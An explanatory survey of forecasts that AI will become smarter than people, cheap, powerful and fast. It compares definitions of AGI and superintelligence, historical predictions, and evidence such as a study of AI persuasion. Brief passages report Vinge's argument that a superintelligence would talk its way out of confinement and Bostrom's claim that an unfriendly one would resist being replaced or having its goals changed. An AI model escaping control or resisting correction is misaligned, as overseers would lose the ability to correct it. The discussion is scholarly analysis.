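# Forecasts that AI will be smarter than people, cheap, powerful and fast-changing: grounds and confidence

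## The four forecasts and how to state them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which would otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. People often make four forecasts about AI together: it will become smarter than people, its work will be cheap, it will have large effects on the world, and the change will be fast. These forecasts matter outside academic debate because companies are building towards them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

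Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reserves "AGI" for AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Forecasts that use this stricter definition should give a later date for AGI.

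### What a forecaster has to name

"AI will be smarter than people" cannot turn out false as it stands, because it doesn't specify the tasks. Machines were already better than people at arithmetic when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which notes that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A sceptic can always pick some other task where machines lag.

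A forecast can be tested only if the forecaster names a quantity, a threshold for it, a date, and the conditions under which the forecast applies. Turing did this in the same paper. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) could be programmed to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The quantity is the interrogator's success rate, the threshold is 70 per cent, and the date is about 2000. The storage figure is a condition, so success on a far larger machine would not, strictly, have counted.

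The 70 per cent in Turing's forecast is the pass mark, and he gave no probability that the forecast would come true. He also forecast only that such a program would be *possible*, so a failure by 2000 might show only that nobody had tried hard enough. Still, the forecast is far better than his remark near the end of the paper that machines may "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which has no date or pass mark.

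The conditions attached to a forecast often matter more than they seem to. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) separate the claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 from the claim that, if people create human-level AI, vastly superhuman AI will probably follow. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away can still accept the second claim. Similarly, adding "unless governments or developers deliberately slow the work" keeps a pause from falsifying a forecast that was right about the technology.

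"AI will be cheap" can be restated precisely enough for two people who disagree about it to bet on it. The forecast would be that by the end of 2030, anyone can match the best October 2026 model's score on a named test for less than a hundredth of the October 2026 price, provided that no law restricts the sale. That comes true if the lowest available price falls by roughly a factor of three each year.

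### Medians, intervals and calibration

Most forecasters attach probabilities to their claims. For dates, they usually give a median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. For a crowd, the median is the middle individual answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count as general, a system must pass a set of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour Turing test with images and audio. In February 2025 the site's median, which gives recent forecasts more weight, was mid-2030. In July 2026 it was October 2032, according to Metaculus's list of questions.

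A median alone doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A 90 per cent interval is a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of computation in the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year, but they also report a 90 per cent interval for 2022–2024, from the research organisation Epoch AI, of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. After two years of compounding, the low end gives a factor of about 2 and the high end about 139. Extrapolating a growth rate for a decade makes the range much wider.

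Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Checking this takes many settled forecasts, so nobody can show good calibration with one prediction about superintelligence. Good calibration also doesn't prove knowledge, since someone who gives every fair coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any particular toss will land.

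### Models, compute and benchmarks

A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, often billions. Developers train it by repeatedly running it on examples or practice tasks, measuring the error or reward, and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the result. Running the model, also called inference, means using the finished function to produce an answer. Developers pay for training up front, while the cost of running the model recurs with every use, so a model that is very expensive to build may still be cheap to use.

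Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers commonly charge by the million tokens. The price of a token can fall without lowering the cost per completed task, because one model may use ten times as many tokens as another on the same problem, or fail and have to start again.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product, 11.25, is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. They round it down to 10 and call their figure conservative. The figure is sensitive to its inputs. They also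 cite a sixfold estimate for algorithms, which would double the yearly rate and make the total eight times higher after three years.

To measure how much all this compute improves models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation is not evidence that ability has stopped rising. GPQA, for example, is a benchmark of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by 61 specialists. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on it, and two years later the best models outscored people with doctoral training. They also note that the share of questions with uncontroversial answers is known only to be above 74 per cent, and a test with disputed answers can stop being informative well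 before any model scores 100 per cent.

### Weak, middle and strong versions

Each forecast covers a range of claims, and people who seem to disagree about "AI" are often defending different points on that range.

| Forecast | Weak | Middle | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smarter | Better than most people at many cognitive tasks | Better than the best human expert at virtually all cognitive tasks | Better than large organisations of experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
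| Cheap | The price of a fixed capability keeps falling | For most cognitive tasks that AI can do, the cost per completed task is below the cost of hiring a person | Work at the level of the best human experts costs so little that AI workers could outnumber people |
| Powerful | Changes about as large as those from the internet | Changes about as large as those from industrialisation | Changes comparable to the rise of human life on Earth |
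| Fast | Large changes over several decades | A century of technological progress, at past rates, within a decade | Large changes within months or less |

Some people do hold the extreme positions. Genewein and colleagues use the strong capability threshold to characterise superintelligence. They also describe the opposing view that AGI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The comparison with the rise of human life comes from the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who thought in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the world was on the edge of a change of that size. The weak claim about price is already close to a plain observation. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

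Each cell still needs a date and conditions before it is a complete forecast. The row on power is also weak because there is no agreed unit for how much the internet changed the world, so forecasters tend to use proxies such as economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the phrase "a century in a decade", which has the same problem and also combines two forecasts, one of how much change will happen and one of how long it will take. They make this claim conditional on AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers.

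### Why one forecast does not imply another

AI could be superhuman without being cheap. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory has a system that beats the best expert at virtually every cognitive task, but each serious job costs a billion dollars in compute. Governments might run it a few times a year, and everybody else would go on hiring people. The job might not stay that expensive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, the billion-dollar job would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years and just under a thousand after ten. But they add that more advanced models may need much more compute, and that much useful work may need those models. A given level of ability could then become very cheap while the best available ability stayed expensive.

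Now suppose the reverse, that AI stops improving at the level of an average office worker and the cost of running it drops to a few cents an hour. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar case, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the work that present models can do becomes a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, even if the best models stop improving. Work that still needed a person would become the bottleneck. The effects on jobs and prices could still be very large, so this case also shows that AI could be powerful without superhuman ability.

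A system that could solve any problem but had no money, machinery or network connection could only give advice. It might write reports for a committee that shelves most of them. It would have little power, meaning capacity to bring about changes in the world, because its advice would change things only when somebody acted on it. The statistician I. J. Good imagined machines of roughly this kind in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He called them oracles and expected useful political and economic suggestions from them, provided, he said half-jokingly, that they came in impressive boxes.

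Vinge thought that a highly intelligent system could not be kept confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the person's own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The argument also assumes that the system is trying to get out and that its keepers follow its advice. If both are true, it gives a reason to expect great intelligence to lead to power. That link is causal, so evidence could strengthen or weaken it, and a highly intelligent system that gives advice but stays confined is still a coherent possibility.

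Last, AI might change the world as much as industrialisation did but take eighty years to do so. AI's ability could rise slowly if each equal gain needed a constant multiple of the compute used for the one before. Or ability could rise quickly while everything around it changed no faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from the approval of a COVID vaccine in the United States. A key meeting of the regulator's advisers took place almost a month after the final trial results, and the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Better reasoning would not shorten that notice period, although people could change the rule.

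Someone who asserts all four forecasts is therefore claiming that every one of them is true. Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that a story with many steps can be improbable even when each step is probable.

### Where the forecasts came from

Turing's 1950 paper mainly makes a forecast about capability. The forecast is modest, since a machine could imitate a person for five minutes without surpassing anybody. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. On cost he gave only a rough estimate of labour. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job. A year later he went further, saying that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that he expected machines to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He gave no dates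 for these later forecasts of superhuman ability, speed and power.

Good supplied a mechanism in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The definition guarantees the first step, but an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problem. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society beyond imagining. The paper covers capability, power and speed, with a date and at least a rough probability.

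Good was less optimistic about price. In the 1962 essay he guessed that the first superhuman machine would come in 1978 and be very expensive, though "cheap at the price". He proposed then asking it to design a much cheaper successor. So he expected the cost to fall because of superhuman ability, not as a separate trend. He also accepted that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, leaving machines that were only very useful for finding information, but he did not expect this. Both of his dates for a superhuman machine passed without one.

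Vinge took over Good's argument and added dates. Aware of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability for this interval, which has four years left to run. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If he was wrong, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. He made the strongest claims of anyone here about power and speed, predicting that the human era would end shortly after greater-than-human intelligence arrived and that there might be a runaway in "the blink of an eye". He forecast no price for AI work, but he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs.

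The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider readership while claiming less about dates. Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that superintelligence would arrive within the century, and that it might follow human-level AI fairly soon, but he denied that his argument depended on a breakthrough being close. His boldest claim is about power. He argued that if a superintelligence with unfriendly goals came to exist, it would prevent people from replacing it or changing its goals. Because this claim is conditional, a reader can accept or reject it regardless of how likely or how soon they think superintelligence is.

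## What "better than human" means

A forecaster who gives a date for superintelligence has to define what would count as its arrival. Forecasters' definitions differ considerably in which tasks count, which people the AI must beat, what tools those people may use, how reliable the AI has to be, and whether its cost and speed matter.

### Five definitions in use

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by performance and generality. "Emerging" systems do about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper's "Competent AGI" is close to the usual meaning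 of AGI, and its "Expert AGI" is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's stricter meaning.

Other groups needed a definition for forecasting. AI Impacts, a research organisation, asks AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with professionals in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Genewein and colleagues have the most demanding definition, which is for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

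| Term | Tasks | People the AI must match or beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent AGI | Most cognitive tasks | The median adult who has the skill |
| HLMI | Every task | "Human workers", and at lower cost |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional |
| TED-AI | Virtually all tasks | Top human experts |
| ASI | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010 |

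### Which tasks

People disagree about whether physical work should count. Morris and colleagues don't require it, though they think being able to do it makes a system more general. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus includes one physical task, but a system could pass his test without it. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he would want a single system to succeed at three or more of five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form.

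The difference between "most" and "every" probably matters more, because AI ability is uneven, or "jagged". A system can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another that people find just as easy. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best language models "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality.

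Suppose a profession uses ten skills. AI reaches expert level in one of them each year from 2024 to 2032, and in the tenth only in 2050. AI then has most of the skills in 2029, nine-tenths of them in 2032 and all of them in 2050. Three forecasters who agree on these facts could still give three different dates for when AI becomes better than human, because they define it differently.

Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a system must be tested on or what share it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people can't do everything either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the 2023 scheme classes every system as either narrow or general. Their *Characterizing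 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also grades generality.

### Which people, and with what tools

Most people can't read Hungarian, so a program that can translate a few hundred words of it beats the median person. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the skill in question, which makes their 50th percentile harder to reach than the median of all adults. The definition of HLMI is ambiguous, because "human workers" could mean typical workers or the best ones. The definition of TED-AI is also ambiguous. Lifland and colleagues describe it both as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work, but a lot of white-collar work doesn't need a top expert.

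Outperforming an organisation is much harder than outperforming its best member. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, or about 5,000 careers. Genewein and colleagues also want ASI to finish the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only equalled human experts in every field would fall short of this standard, though no single person comes close to equalling them all. They accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI.

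They limit the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. A fixed baseline is better for forecasting, but an employer deciding whether to keep a member of staff needs a baseline that reflects current tools.

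### Reliability, cost and speed

Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to a person's. Morris and colleagues similarly say that a model's skill at code or mathematics isn't good enough if the results aren't reliably correct. Small error rates add up over long tasks. If errors are independent and go uncorrected, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent. On a test of single steps, the two systems would score less than five percentage points apart.

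HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". It therefore combines the forecast about ability with the forecast about price, so an AI that outperformed everyone but cost more than human workers wouldn't qualify. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which has to be better than people at every cognitive task but doesn't have to be cheaper.

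Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the meaning of "intelligence", but anyone forecasting what employers will do still needs to know what the AI costs.

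The AI Futures Project handles these conditions differently, by asking what a company would give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading AI company would let its software engineers go rather than stop using AI for coding. Similarly, an AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Reliability, speed and cost would all affect such a choice. But a company might keep the AI for the volume of work it does even if engineers were still better at parts of the job, and no company is likely to test this by giving up one or the other.

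### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He estimated that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human's could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists today across many very general fields. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. People can learn calculus, but chimpanzees couldn't, even with more time or more companions. A quality superintelligence might have a similar advantage over people.

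Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so the distinction may matter less in the long run, though it matters a good deal for recognising the first superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues avoid the issue by looking only at performance, and their ASI may be a collective of millions of copies.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

All these definitions use people as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for any agent, meaning anything that chooses actions. They take intelligence to be a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a formula:

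Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, so it supplies both a situation and a goal. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward stays within a limit. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

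The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess extremely well but gets a very low score, because it can do nothing else and chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general method for calculating K. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run for ever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will stop. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) developed such a test in *An Approximation of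 the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents scores higher, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. A more serious problem for comparing AI with people is that, as Legg and Hutter concede, people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. A machine might therefore score higher than people on Υ and still be unable to run a school. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the measure to tasks people care about, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees.

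### Five hard cases

A calculator beats everybody at arithmetic but satisfies none of the general definitions. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 because they don't count it as AI. On performance alone, it would belong with their superhuman narrow systems.

AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, gets the top narrow grade because it is judged better at this than the world's leading scientists. It isn't an AGI or a superintelligence under any of the five definitions, and Genewein and colleagues rule it out by name.

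A model might prove new theorems but be unable to reliably book a room for forty people and notice when the booking falls through. This example exaggerates a real pattern. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, alongside weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The model wouldn't qualify as HLMI, since booking a room is a task. It would also fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test if the weakness spoiled its work in even one office occupation. Whether it is TED-AI depends on how many exceptions "virtually" allows. Morris and colleagues give two answers. Their scale requires a standard of performance on most cognitive tasks, which the model may well reach. But they also write that a system isn't an AGI at that level if there are several tasks that people can typically do and it can't.

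A thousand copies of an average mind are harder to classify. Each copy is an AGI in Genewein and colleagues' sense. Together they can process invoices a thousand times as fast as one copy, but they may be no better than one at a proof that none of them can follow. They also can't correct each other as a mixed group can. If 1,001 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will almost certainly be right, whereas the majority of 1,001 copies that all make the same mistakes will be right only 60 per cent of the time. The group isn't a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since larger organisations of abler people already exist, and it is nowhere near ASI. Yet it could do much of the work of a mid-sized company, so AI could threaten office jobs without being superintelligent.

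A person assisted by AI may outperform both the best unaided person and the AI alone. This doesn't count towards HLMI, which concerns unaided machines. Morris and colleagues put computing that relies on people at Level 0, the same level as calculators. The AI Futures Project's company tests also exclude assisted people, because the company must choose between people without AI and AI without people. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that covers assisted people, under which AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to performance. They decide against it because it would be harder to meet and might suggest that people had become obsolete, when people would still have to use the AI to get results they found worthwhile.

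### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts also asks in its surveys about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for all tasks (HLMI) and in 2116 for all occupations. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring full automation or come close to it. In the latest round, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

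Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked about several specific ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and this may have changed their expectations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions exclude adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, makes this last mistake when it describes full automation as requiring economic deployment.

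A gap of more than fifty years between two such similar events probably reflects how people read the questions more than any real difference between the events. Other definitions differ in substance, and sometimes a system that meets one must also meet another. A system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks also beats the median skilled adult at most of them, so TED-AI can't be more likely than Competent AGI by any given date. Neither HLMI nor ASI implies the other, because ASI could at first be too expensive to count as HLMI, and cheap machines could outdo individual workers at every task without matching tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

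Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

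## The argument that AI will surpass human ability

The usual argument that AI will become smarter than people has four premises:

1. Machines can, in principle, do whatever human thinking does.
2. Human ability is not a ceiling for machines.
3. Training can take an AI system past the people whose work it learned from.
4. Development continues for long enough.

If all four hold, AI will probably overtake people at some point. The argument doesn't establish when, and its strength depends on how many tasks the forecast covers. Someone may accept that training can take AI past human level at chess but doubt that it can do the same for running a school. That doubt is compatible with the weak version of the forecast but not with the middle one, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

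### Can machines do what human thinking does?

The main reason to think AI will surpass human ability is that the brain is a physical system. If a computer can simulate any physical process closely enough, it can simulate a brain, and the simulation will answer questions as the brain would. This only shows that human-level performance is possible, and AI doesn't have to be built this way. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar assumption about physics and computation as widely accepted, though some dispute it.

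The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle argued that he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle may be right, but because his example assumes that the answers are this good, it can't count against a forecast about performance. He also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but most cognitive work is more like calculation, where a simulation gives the same result as the real thing.

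The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers couldn't match human skill because it doesn't consist of following explicit rules. A skilled person sees at once what matters in a situation, and Dreyfus thought this depended on having a body and a life among other people. Later psychology mostly supports his description of skill. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research in which experienced firefighters recognise a familiar kind of fire and know what to do, while novices laboriously compare options. But Dreyfus was criticising programs that ran on handwritten rules. Neural networks learn from examples which cues matter, much as the firefighters do, so his conclusion about machines has held up less well than his account of skill. He may still be right about some tasks that require a body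 or long acquaintance with particular people.

The physicist Roger Penrose also made a claim about performance, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel had proved that if a set of formal rules that a computer can follow is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, it leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they must be doing something that no computer can do. But they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules might describe a human mind. Turing had already replied in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. Even if Penrose is right, the limit may matter little in practice, because nearly all published theorems have proofs within standard formal systems. His argument allows that a computer could find such proofs, so an AI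 that finds one does not refute him.

### Is human ability a ceiling?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Neither constraint applies to a data centre, so it would be a coincidence if machines stopped improving at exactly the human level. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve. Such a system can read several books in seconds, think faster on faster hardware, hold far more in working memory than a person can, and move to a better computer.

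The largest difference between AI and people is probably that AI can be copied. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once a model has learned a skill, its owner can duplicate it exactly, memories included. Copies can also pool what they learn. If a thousand copies practise on different cases, each works out small adjustments to its own numbers, a computer averages the adjustments, and every copy then benefits from all thousand sets of cases. This works directly only if the copies are alike. Genewein and colleagues also warn that records of what somebody else did may not be enough to learn how to act.

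Machines have disadvantages too. Analogue systems such as brains could in principle use less energy than digital machines. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little per second. A machine without that limit may never need to form such abstractions.

Some limits apply to any intelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light, but light is over two million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, so this limit is far above human level. Complexity theory sets other limits. For example, there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible round trips through 60 cities, far too many to check one by one. But programs have found a route through tens of thousands of cities and proved it was the shortest, by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Genewein and colleagues note that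 these bounds often concern the worst case, and that finding a good solution in practice can take much less computation.

Missing data is a more serious limit. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of measurements would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Lawrence concludes from this sort of arithmetic that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because decisions depend on predictions.

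Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His best evidence comes from the Good Judgement Project, a contest in forecasting political and economic events, in which the best amateurs were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. After one year these "superforecasters" had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. The Brier score measures the error in stated probabilities. On the scale used, zero is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a probability of 65 per cent would score about 0.25, and one who always gave it 57 per cent would score about 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

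This shows that it was possible to forecast better than the professionals, though it doesn't show how much better than the superforecasters anyone could do. A central part of the superforecasters' method was to think of many factors that might make an event happen and judge the relevance of each one. Machines could give this much more time and attention, so they could probably do at least somewhat better. The room for improvement must vary a great deal by task. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, whereas computers became so much better than people at chess that world champions gave up serious matches against them years ago. Sotala cites a view that long-term political events are practically impossible to forecast, in which case a superintelligence might forecast them little better than someone who reads the newspaper.

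### A direct comparison in persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better AI is than skilled people at changing somebody's mind. In the main experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. To give the human debaters, who included four world champions, a fair chance, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered a top prize of £1,000.

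| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI, but the debaters' own results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

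In the most informative part of the experiment, the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The AI's messages were about as persuasive as those of some of the best debaters in the world, and without the limits it won because it could write so much more. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like speed superintelligence at one task. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

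AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In a further experiment, the AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The results cover text conversations between strangers who had signed up for paid surveys. People might do better in speech, where a machine would gain little from producing five times as many words because the listener would have to sit through them. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. By then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even so, the results are strong evidence that AI has passed expert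 level at persuasion, a social skill in which many people would have expected humans to stay ahead for longer.

### Can training go past its human data?

A language model first learns to predict the next token in text that people have written. A natural objection is that a perfect imitator of people would be no better than people. Imitation can still produce unusual breadth, because one model learns from specialists in every field at once, but that breadth wouldn't solve a problem that none of the specialists could solve.

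Developers get past this limit by training models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. No person has to know how to solve the problem, as long as the program can check the answer.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned without any human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search used these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the final results of the games. The improved network guided a better search, and the cycle continued until AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs. Silver and colleagues (2017) had tested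 the value of human data directly in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using a predecessor of AlphaZero. They trained one network to copy expert moves and another purely by playing against itself. The network trained on expert moves was better at predicting what professionals would do, but it lost to the self-trained network.

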